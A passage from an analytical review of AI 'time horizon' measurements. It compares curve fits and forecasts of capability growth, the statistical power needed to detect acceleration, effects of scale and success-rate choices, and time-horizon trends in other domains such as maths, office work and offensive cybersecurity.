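| Trend in ability | 50% time horizon reaches one month | 95% interval | Reaches 125 years | 95% interval |
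|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The S-curve almost never reached either length. Moss considers all the intervals too narrow, because the model treats human times as exact.

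The power law can describe growth faster or slower than exponential, depending on whether its exponent is above or below one. The fitted exponent was above one, which counts against slower-than-exponential growth. But that conclusion depends on the choice of curve, because the S-curve, whose growth slows, matched the data equally well.

Moss then tried a trend that becomes infinite at a finite date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values, called the prior, and the data shift or narrow it. Here the range of dates hardly moved, so any date a forecaster gets from this model is the one they assumed at the start. The TH1.1 results fit an early date and a late one about equally well, which doesn't make a singularity less likely.

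Later measurements provide a rough test of the linear and quadratic trends. Moss's "month" seems to be a calendar month of about 720 hours. METR's working month of 167 hours would imply a best time horizon of under one hour at the end of 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 already had about five. The linear trend, traced back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling, gives about 21 hours for November 2026. A quadratic that starts at four to five hours in late 2025 and meets both of Moss's dates gives about 40 hours. METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra, which Faisal describes as about a work week, matches the quadratic.

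This is weak evidence for acceleration. The fast end of the linear trend's interval, with a doubling time of 3.7 months and a crossing in March 2028, gives 36 hours. METR had also changed its task set by then, and a difference of one doubling, from 20 to 40 hours, is no larger than its usual margin of error.

Another quadratic forecast did badly over the same months. On 20 February, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6, the blogger akimakimov (2026) fitted seven curves to 13 record-setting models in *AGI Progress Journal*. The quadratic and the S-curve both had an R² of 0.975, and an exponential fitted only to models from 2024 onwards had 0.978. The blogger nevertheless chose the quadratic as the best fit, called the acceleration "robust" and projected a time horizon of 168 hours for October 2026. The November measurement was about a quarter of that. The same post included an exponential with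 a 124-day doubling time, which reached 24 hours in September and, if extended to November, would have been close to the measurement.

Moss's data ended just before Opus 4.6, while akimakimov's included it as the final point, using the 14.5-hour estimate that METR later corrected to 12 hours. The analyses differ in other ways, but the newest point strongly influences any quadratic fit. If that point is too high, the curve bends upward too sharply, and extrapolation magnifies the error.

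### S-curves and their ceilings

The same record can also suggest that growth is about to stop. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the data support a plateau about as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025:

h(t) = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁t + δ₂)))

Here γ is the ceiling. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, stops getting steeper at an inflection point, and then levels off. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's paper had placed the inflection far in the future. From their own fit, they dated it to 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

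That date implies a ceiling, because this curve is at exactly half its maximum at its inflection point. In June 2025 the best time horizon was between o3's 1.5 hours and Grok 4's 1.8, so the fitted curve would level off between three and four hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, as AXRP reports, although the estimate's error bar included the ceiling. Opus 4.6 followed in February at about 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. By November the best measurement was more than ten times the ceiling.

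Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which gives a reason for the plateau. It treats an AI model's ability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base term represents what a language model can do without reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for models that lack it. Each term follows its own S-curve. In this account, scaling up data and model size drove exponential growth until the gains ran out, and reasoning then drove further growth. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base term and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning term. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

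This forecast also failed, at least on the timing. By the inflection point, reasoning would have made half of its eventual contribution, so the time horizon could only roughly double afterwards. A trend that passes through GPT-5's result and doubles every seven months reaches about seven hours in July 2026, which would put the plateau near 14 hours. METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview in May, before the predicted slowdown had begun, and Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities were still improving rapidly in November.

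Ge and colleagues scored the curves in a way that favoured their conclusion. They compared squared errors in the time horizon, apparently in minutes, and got 27 for the simple S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. On this scale, a 10% error for GPT-5 adds 188 squared minutes, while an estimate for GPT-2 that is ten times too high adds less than 0.1. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR instead minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally at every length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, that their models have more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

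Their mathematics also sits awkwardly with the speed-up since 2024. They prove a result for a product of k S-curves whose inflections are evenly spaced, a distance α apart. Before the first inflection the product grows like exp(kx). Between the first and the last, its logarithm is approximately

−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²

The slope of this expression is k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero, so growth is fastest at the beginning and doubling times lengthen as each technology matures. In METR's data, however, doubling times are shorter after 2024. The simplified model in the proof can't reproduce this, but the fitted two-part model can, because the gains from reasoning start late and add to the earlier gains.

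Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they leave open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will follow. If growth comes from a series of technologies that each level off, extending the past exponential trend assumes that the next one will arrive on time, and fitting curves to past time horizons can't test that assumption.

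A fit also cannot locate a ceiling before growth has clearly begun to slow. METR objects to S-curves in general because their left half looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The two fits from February 2026 support this objection. The simple S-curve of Ge and colleagues levels off at three to four hours, while akimakimov, who included a few newer models and measured errors differently, got a ceiling of about 410 hours.

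### How much data a test would need

Starting from one hour, the time horizon after twenty months is 96 hours on the r = 0.9 curve and 32 hours with a constant four-month doubling time, a threefold difference. The upper bound of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower bound, so one measurement that imprecise at the end of the period would not be enough to distinguish the two curves.

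Telling the two curves apart in practice is harder still, because an exponential with a steady doubling time of 3.04 months would start and end at the same values as the r = 0.9 curve. The only difference left to detect is in the middle, where the r = 0.9 curve is 0.56 of a doubling below the exponential.

Suppose that METR measures N record-setting models at equal intervals of m months, and that each deviates from the trend independently, by a typical σ doublings. The analyst fits

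log₂ h = a + bt + ct²

and asks whether c is reliably above zero. A sag of 0.56 over 20 months corresponds to c = 4 × 0.56/20², or 0.0056. The standard error of c, which is the typical error in its estimate, is

σ / √(m⁴ · N(N² − 1)(N² − 4)/180)

With eight models and a scatter of half a doubling, the standard error is 0.0047. This puts the true curvature 1.2 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold for statistical significance of about two. The table shows how often a test at that threshold would detect the curvature, and how many models it would need to detect it four times out of five.

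| Typical scatter around the trend | Chance of detection with 8 models | Models needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 22% | 67 |
| One third of a doubling | 43% | 28 |
| One quarter of a doubling | 66% | 14 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. The exponential akimakimov fitted to models from 2024 onwards missed them by a third of a doubling on average. METR's error bars on individual models imply more scatter, but much of that error is shared by all models and so doesn't scatter them around the line.

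More models would help, but record-setting ones appear far more slowly than 28 in 20 months. Measuring every notable release would fill some gaps, and running older models on the newer tasks would lengthen the data series. Reducing the scatter is more effective, since cutting it from half a doubling to a quarter of a doubling lowers the number of models needed by 53. Adding more long tasks would reduce the scatter most for the newest models, which have the most influence on the curvature.

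A longer period is better than either. Over 30 months instead of 20, the sag in the r = 0.9 curve grows from 0.56 to 2.1 doublings. Twelve models would then be enough to detect it almost every time, even with a scatter of half a doubling. But by then the time horizon would be about 9,100 hours, or more than four working years. A curve that starts at one hour passes 200 hours, the length of the longest tasks in TH2, after 22 months, so METR would run out of long enough tasks before the 30 months were over.

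METR's trend line shows how little evidence a few months of new data can add. Its doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days in January 2026, and Metavert gives 129 days for October, with an interval from 104 to 158, after including models up to Claude Mythos Preview. If doubling times had been shrinking at r = 0.9 since GPT-4, the extra models should have brought the average down to about 120 days. The stable figure is slight evidence for a constant rate, but 120 is well inside the interval, and the 16-hour limit of TH1.1 may have held the newest estimates down.

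These calculations test only whether the trend curves at all. Distinguishing a smooth curve from a single break requires much more precise data. Two straight segments that meet near the middle of the 20 months can follow the r = 0.9 curve to within about 5%, and no time-horizon estimate is nearly that precise, so it is unsurprising that Epoch's smooth curves fit almost as well as its pair of lines. The two explanations diverge only after the 20 months, when the broken line continues straight and the smooth curve keeps getting steeper.

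### The starting year

Whether the trend appears to bend depends on where the data begin. Moss's main analysis used TH1.1, whose earliest results come from 2023 models, and a straight line fit as well as any other trend. A METR researcher replied that measurements go back to GPT-2, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. Moss then added the older models. The scores of the four trends still differed by only about three points, but the data now had a visible kink that no single smooth trend fit well. A line with one break was the obvious candidate, but Moss didn't test it because the computation took too long.

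A smooth curve fitted across a one-time increase in the growth rate will show it as continuing acceleration. For example, a time horizon might double every seven months for 28 months and every four months from then on. If the data cover the first 48 months, a quadratic that matches the horizon's logarithm at the start, middle and end implies a doubling time of 3.6 months at the end of the data and 3.1 months a year later, when the true figure is still four. Two years after the end of the data, the quadratic's forecast is 3.3 times too high.

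Starting late has the opposite risk. Over only two years, gradual acceleration bends the trend too little to see, so a straight line will look adequate even if doubling times have been shrinking throughout. Epoch's data lie between these cases. They include enough models from before o1-preview to reveal a change, but the newer line covers only about a year and a half, too short to show whether that line is curving upwards.

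Fits that start early also include a different kind of measurement. GPT-2 can't operate METR's agent software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on all the longer tasks. Its two-second time horizon comes from a separate set of 66 very short tasks, which METR wrote to extend the chart backwards. As a check, Kwa and colleagues extended the trend from the longer tasks back to 2019 and found that it agreed with the full record within the margin of error. That margin was wide, and the check included only two models from 2023, so a mismatch between the short and long tasks could still account for part of the bend.

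## How the choice of scale bends the curve

A mismatch between METR's very short tasks and its longer ones would bend the trend, because a doubling would mean something different at the bottom of the chart than at the top. Timing every task accurately would not remove the problem, because whether growth is "superexponential" depends on the scale of the vertical axis. The same test results fit any scale that keeps the models in the same order, and switching scales can turn a straight line into a curve.

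Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same increase in warmth. If hours of time horizon were such a scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (five hours) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would exceed all previous progress in AI. A logarithmic axis avoids that absurdity, but using one requires assuming that going from one minute to two takes as much improvement as going from one week to two.

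Lewis also doubts that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) independently confirms the speed-up of 2024. People design benchmarks to separate the current models, so a change in benchmark design can stretch or compress the scale. METR acknowledges that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. The ECI's statistical method can separate faster progress from a change in the benchmarks only under the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise along a curve of the same shape. This makes the ECI weaker evidence for the speed-up, although an artefact would have had to affect both the ECI and METR's time horizons at about the same time.

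Hours have an advantage over an index for forecasting. People want to know when agents will manage month-long tasks, which depends on how fast AI improves and on how much harder tasks get as they get longer.

### Converting human time into difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian estimated these two things separately, from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. Their preferred model uses item response theory:

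log-odds of success = ability − b × difficulty

difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + task-family effect + individual task effect

METR's method in effect assumes f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

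To test the curve, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the 79 task families and predicted the results on the hidden ones. On average, the spline predicted more accurately than the straight line by all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes. The two approaches give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the conversion barely changes the newest measurements.

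The shape of f determines what steady progress looks like on METR's chart. If ability rises at a constant rate, the doubling time is proportional to the steepness of f, so intrinsic acceleration is the claim that f keeps getting flatter as tasks get longer. The fitted f flattens at two minutes, steepens again at 30 minutes, and is roughly straight from there to about a day. Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also found little curvature in the relationship. This is some evidence against intrinsic acceleration so far, but it rests on few long tasks, and Lifland expects most of the acceleration to come at greater lengths.

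GPT-4 was already in the flat stretch in March 2023, with a horizon of about four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it in February 2025, at around 50 minutes. If horizons grew steadily between those dates, they reached 30 minutes, where the flat stretch ends, in about September 2024. The flat stretch therefore covers 2023 and most of 2024, which is when the trend seems to have sped up. Easier doublings may have caused the change, though Nguyen and Fithian don't draw this inference.

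METR's estimates don't fit a steady rise in ability, which should have made horizons grow unusually fast in the flat stretch and then return to their old pace.

| Period | Best 50% time horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to March 2023, before the flat stretch and into it | 2 seconds to 4 minutes | 7.1 months |
| March 2023 to February 2025, mostly in the flat stretch | 4 to 50 minutes | 6.3 months |
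| February 2025 to November 2026, after the flat stretch | 50 minutes to about 40 hours | 3.8 months |

Growth was only slightly faster while agents crossed the flat stretch, and most of the speed-up came afterwards, when each doubling should have become harder again. So easier doublings could explain a small part of the change around 2023–2024, but none of the faster growth since. If anything, allowing for the flat stretch makes the later speed-up in ability larger.

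The flat stretch may explain why METR's error bars for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains about this overlap because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, was obviously better. If three-minute and 20-minute tasks are about equally hard, an agent that completes half of the former will complete nearly half of the latter, so it is difficult to tell where its success rate crosses 50%.

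METR's published trend probably contains little distortion from this source. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's chart, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). Their own corrected time horizons matched METR's series less closely. METR fits one straight line through results at every task length, so a local flat stretch barely changes the line. Its chart may therefore be closer to a plot of ability than of time horizons in the strict sense. The speed-up since 2024 also appears on the ability scale.

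f may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could fall on another flat stretch or on a steep one, and that checks that assume a straight line wouldn't detect either. If each doubling between 30 hours and TH2's limit of about 200 hours needed only half as much improvement as earlier ones, a four-month doubling time would shrink to two months without AI improving any faster.

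### Horizons measured against people

Another proposal changes the success rate that defines the horizon. The online essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to METR's use of a 50% success rate at every task length, because people also succeed less often on longer tasks. It instead defines a human-relative horizon, the task length at which an agent's success rate falls below that of the people METR hired.

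Both success rates follow curves of the kind METR fits. With s for the fall in log-odds each time task length doubles, and primes for people:

agent's log-odds = a − s · log₂ t

people's log-odds = a′ − s′ · log₂ t

The two are equal at

log₂ t = (a − a′) / (s − s′)

If the agent's slope s falls to the human slope s′, the denominator reaches zero and this horizon becomes infinite. The agent is then more reliable than people at every task length, provided a is larger than a′. The ordinary 50% horizon is at log₂ t = a/s, which becomes infinite only if s reaches zero, meaning that longer tasks are no harder than shorter ones. METR's contractors were far from that, with a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a fitted success rate of 22% at 16 hours.

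GPT-5's human-relative horizon was about 4.5 hours, and that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, was about 7.3 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, the formula gave 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The essay warns against taking this number literally. The formula's denominator is the difference between the model's slope and the human slope of 0.38. That difference was only 0.02 for Opus 4.5, which had a slope of 0.40, compared with 0.20 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a slope of 0.58.

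The table keeps the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at its measured 4 hours 49 minutes and changes only the slope.

| Agent's slope | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.58 | 38 hours |
| 0.50 | 148 hours |
| 0.45 | 1,700 hours |
| 0.42 | 140,000 hours |
| 0.40 | 4 billion hours |
| 0.38 | infinite |

(The fifth row falls short of the published figure because the slopes are rounded.)

On an exponential fit, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same years. This difference could arise even if agents weren't catching up with the human slope. If s stays constant, each doubling of the 50% horizon produces s/(s − s′) doublings of the human-relative one. At a typical s of 0.53, that is 3.5 doublings, which shortens the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. Steady exponential growth in METR's horizon would then appear as faster,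 but still exponential, growth in the human-relative one.

The author nevertheless finds that a hyperbola fits the human-relative horizon better than an exponential does. The comparison used Akaike weights, which divide a total of 1 among competing curves according to how well they fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The hyperbola received 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential was slightly ahead, at 0.55 to 0.45. These weights exclude GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author cautions that they change a lot with the choice of models.

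Only a falling slope can produce the extra bend, and the evidence for one is weak. Even among OpenAI's models, release date explained only about 30% of the variation in slope. If that trend continued, agents would match the human slope in about 2029, whereas the hyperbola put the date in September 2026. In March, METR tested different success curves on hidden task families and found that a single slope shared by all models predicted better than a separate slope for each. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on nearly all their measures. Much of the apparent difference between models' slopes may therefore be noise. With a shared slope, the human-relative horizon grows exponentially whenever the 50% horizon does.

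The human curve is also uncertain. METR usually had about four attempts per task, none on tasks longer than a day, and it thinks its contractors had too little incentive to finish the long ones. If they could complete half of 16-hour tasks, instead of 22%, the human-relative horizon of Opus 4.5 would drop from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have a horizon of 39 minutes on the same assumption, so the order of the models would change. The date at which the hyperbola becomes infinite would move much less, to December 2026, or to April 2027 if people could complete 80% of such tasks.

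The measure can also fall when a model's results improve. When METR erased Claude Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks, the model's success curve became much steeper. If the human curve is the same on the newer task set, this lowers the model's human-relative horizon from at least hundreds of billions of minutes to about 90 hours.

### The 50% and 80% horizons

The trends in 50% and 80% horizons are very similar over the long run, as METR says, but they diverged during 2025.

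| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 10 |

GPT-5's 80% figure comes from tdo, who gives 20 minutes as the previous record. The last row uses TH1.1 and the others use TH1.0. Over these 12 months, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.1 months and the 80% horizon every 5.4 months. Compared with the historical doubling time of seven months, the 50% horizon suggests a dramatic acceleration and the 80% horizon a modest one.

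Most of this disagreement comes from letting each model have its own slope. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so both series must have the same doubling times and the same bend. Figures in METR's March note imply that a shared slope would give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. This would lower the newest point in the 50% series by half a doubling.

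Other reasonable curves had a similar effect, lowering recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raising 80% horizons by up to 100%. Under METR's standard fit, a rough and very uncertain correction for errors in human completion times lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a third but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. Adjustments like these mainly affect the newest models, so they would remove some of the upward bend in the 50% series as it stood in early 2026.

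Moss makes a much larger claim about 80% horizons, that METR's are about ten times too long. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so Moss distinguishes two kinds of 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which its success rate averages 80% over all tasks of that length. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on an average one-hour task, but half of all one-hour tasks are three log-odds units easier than average and half are three units harder. Its chances are 99% on the easy ones and 17% on the hard ones, which average to 58%, so it would need shorter tasks to average 80%. At 50% success the gains and losses cancel, so both definitions give the same horizon.

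For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's figure of 15 minutes is close to the typical horizon, and Moss concluded that METR was measuring the wrong thing.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the method is closer to the marginal definition, because the fit at any length uses every attempt at every task of that length. METR never calculates an average difficulty, so it couldn't have found the typical horizon. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to report. But Barry's own model, which uses that definition, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best recent models. Barry suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in estimated human times for real variation in difficulty. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical horizon, but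 doubted that it measures the marginal one. Moss also said that 80% estimates currently depend mostly on prior assumptions.

METR's March note provides a fairly direct check. Some of the methods METR tried on Opus 4.6 assume no particular curve and average the results on tasks of similar length, which is almost the definition of a marginal success rate. The 80% horizon varied by about a factor of two across all the reasonable methods, so a tenfold overestimate should have been obvious.

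Even if Moss were right, the correction would mainly lower the estimated horizons. If difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length, the marginal horizon is a constant fraction of the typical one, so the line on a logarithmic chart moves down without changing its slope or bend. Moss estimates that the correction shifts forecasts by no more than about a year. In Moss's tables, the date when the 80% horizon reaches one month moves by 11 months under the quadratic trend, from February 2028 to January 2029, but under the linear trend, in which doublings don't get faster over time, it moves by 20 months.

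The correction would bend the curve only if the variation in difficulty changed with task length. That could happen in METR's data, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated human times, and errors in those estimates look like extra variation in difficulty. The marginal 80% horizon would then fall further behind the 50% horizon as agents reached longer tasks, which could hide real acceleration.

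## Growth of time horizons on other sets of tasks

If the speed-up since 2024 came from something peculiar to METR's tasks, such as the estimated lengths of the longest ones, it should disappear when other people choose the tasks and determine human completion times differently. Several groups have estimated time horizons for mathematics, office work, hacking and other fields. Most found doubling times of between two and six months for recent models, so the fast pace is not confined to METR's tasks. Few of these series are long or precise enough to show whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

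### Nine existing benchmarks

The widest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR took nine existing benchmarks with published scores for many models and estimated how long their tasks take people, using sources that varied greatly in quality.

| Benchmark | Source of the human times | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Two experts' notes on how long each question took | 2 to 6 months |
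| MATH (competition maths) | METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems | 2 to 6 months |
| Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | Kwa's estimate of how to divide a three-hour exam among 15 questions | about 3 months |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | Kwa's rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| OSWorld and WebArena (using a computer or website) | Recordings of people doing the tasks | similar to the above |
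| Tesla's self-driving software | Distance between human interventions, at an assumed speed | about 20 months |

In science, maths and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, with METR's own tasks in the middle of the range. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at about the same rate, roughly two years behind. METR found that every series was consistent with exponential or slightly superexponential growth, and that none was slowing. METR based this on smooth curves fitted to rough data, and warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

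Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both a model's horizon and the slope of its success curve. For those benchmarks, METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks. It could check this assumption on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope was much steeper, so assuming the flatter slope made horizons appear to grow faster than they did.

### Flat success curves and short doubling times

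A simple formula explains this effect. Let s be the fall in the log-odds of success when a task becomes twice as long, and g the monthly rise in the log-odds on tasks of a fixed length. After s/g months, an agent does as well on tasks twice as long as it used to do on the original ones, so

doubling time = s / g

If success hardly depends on length, s is small, and even slow improvement produces a short doubling time.

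*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of professional work. It used 6,648 text-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. Experienced workers reported how long the tasks take and judged whether a manager would accept a model's answer without edits. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of task that the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. When the answer had to be better than an average worker's, the doubling time was 1.6 months.

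In these data, making a task ten times longer cuts the odds of success by only 24%. Mertens and colleagues reanalysed the results of Kwa and colleagues in the same way and found a cut of 66%. If the odds had fallen that steeply in the newer data, the same monthly improvement would have doubled the time horizon about every 11 months instead of every 2.7. Mertens and colleagues warn about this effect and prefer to track success rates directly. Progress looks much less dramatic by that measure, with failure rates halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

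METR would have excluded this study under the rule it used for its own comparison. It left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%, and in this study the increase is about 8%.

The horizon estimate is also unstable when the curve is this flat. An early version of the study, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, gave the best models of mid-2024 a 50% success rate on tasks of three to four hours. The July version gives them about 60% on tasks of 1.5 hours, which implies a 50% horizon of more than 40 hours.

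Mertens and colleagues checked the shape of the trend. Separate estimates for each quarter stayed reasonably close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the slope of the success curve did not change significantly. However, six quarters is too short a period for gentle acceleration to be visible.

In some professions, models can improve but have no meaningful time horizon, so time horizons can't show whether their progress is accelerating. In about half of the 22 job families, including legal work and healthcare, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between a task's length and a model's success. For example, models produced acceptable answers to about half of the legal tasks, whether these were short or long.

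### Mathematics problems with recorded solving times

The fastest growth on tasks with recorded human times comes from Project Euler, a website that publishes mathematical problems for people to solve by programming. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) analysed 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 recent problems. The site records how long after publication each user first submits a correct answer. Slower users may have started late, so the paper uses the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time for each problem. This probably understates how long a typical strong solver needs, but an error of the same percentage on every problem would not affect the doubling time.

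The best 50% horizon rose from about five minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A straight line through the seven record-setting models gives a doubling time of about 75 days, compared with METR's 131 days for 2023 to 2025. Holmes and Schmitt call the 75-day figure a descriptive statistic, not a stable law. Only three or four of the problems took people longer than the best models' horizons, and the 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

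GPT-5, released in August 2025, near the middle of the period, had a horizon of 0.56 hours. This implies that horizons doubled about every 51 days before its release and about every 72 days afterwards. Growth on these problems was therefore extremely fast but, if anything, slowing. The error bars are wide enough that the true trend could have curved either way.

The same data show how much the software around a model can affect its measured time horizon. Grok 4 Fast had a horizon of 0.32 hours when researchers simply gave it the problem, and 1.73 hours inside an agent that could break problems down and try again. That is 2.4 doublings, or about six months of progress at 75 days per doubling, with no change in the model. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the number of attempts and the tools also differed. Still, a group that improves its agent software over time could measure a different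 growth rate for the same models than a group that keeps its software fixed.

### Human times without timing people

Epoch AI found that scores on WeirdML follow a single straight line, and the benchmark also has a time-horizon series. Its creator couldn't afford to pay people to do the 17 machine-learning tasks, and instead asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach various scores on each. By these estimates, the 50% horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time was 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

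The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator estimated times for three of the tasks before seeing the models' answers, and got about a third of the models' figure for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest. Recalibrating the whole series to the creator's estimates lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months (interval 4.4 to 6.8). An error that grows with task length in this way changes the trend's slope but does not necessarily make it curve.

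The WeirdML series has no visible kink in 2024, but it includes only a couple of models from before then, so a switch to faster growth could easily have gone unnoticed. A single exponential fits the ten record-setting models well, which counts slightly against continuing acceleration since mid-2023. METR's doubling time for roughly the same years, 131 days (4.3 months), is within the original interval and just below the recalibrated one.

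*BRIDGE* (2026) goes further and uses AI models' results to infer how long tasks take humans. It estimates each task's difficulty from how well models do on it, then uses an equation to convert difficulty into hours. The resulting horizons double about every six months. The method is a useful check on how fast models are improving, but it can't test whether long tasks are getting easier relative to their length, because it infers those lengths from the models' performance.

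### Offensive cybersecurity

Hacking has the most repeated estimates of any field, and two groups have reported a shorter doubling time for recent models. The earliest estimate, from July 2025, is in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which applied METR's method to five sets of tasks. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon doubled about every five months. A follow-up, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), listed the weaknesses of that work: models had only one attempt at each task, many human completion times relied on AI estimates, and all the long tasks came from hacking competitions.

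Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, later used 291 tasks and had ten security professionals calibrate the human times. According to Clark, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. These figures imply that horizons doubled about every 14 months before 2024, but that early pace is based on three models: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The two strongest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of just over three hours, above both trend lines. This could be a sign of further acceleration, or only of two good results at the end of the series.

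The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported the clearest sequence of falling doubling-time estimates. For the tasks in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts had timed over a third and estimated how long the rest would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

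Superexponential growth would produce a sequence like this, but there are other explanations. The November estimate used even fewer models than the February one, and the two may not cover the same period. The February figure is fairly robust, since leaving out any one model still gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Growth since then is much less certain, because AISI's tasks had become too easy. Its longest task takes experts 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the task length at which it would begin to fail is unknown. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models represent an isolated jump or a new, faster trend.

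Evidence that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans also points to a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025. GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. Later models should stay about seven months ahead of the old trend if this was a single jump, but their lead should keep growing if progress has become permanently faster.

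Limits on computation make the trend harder to interpret. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because success rates without the limit were too high for it to calculate a horizon. When Lyptus raised its limit from two million tokens to ten million, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the recent growth rate Lyptus measured, an increase that large would take about ten months. AISI finds that newer models benefit most from higher token limits, so a fixed limit lowers their measured horizons the most and could hide some acceleration.

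### The same models in every series

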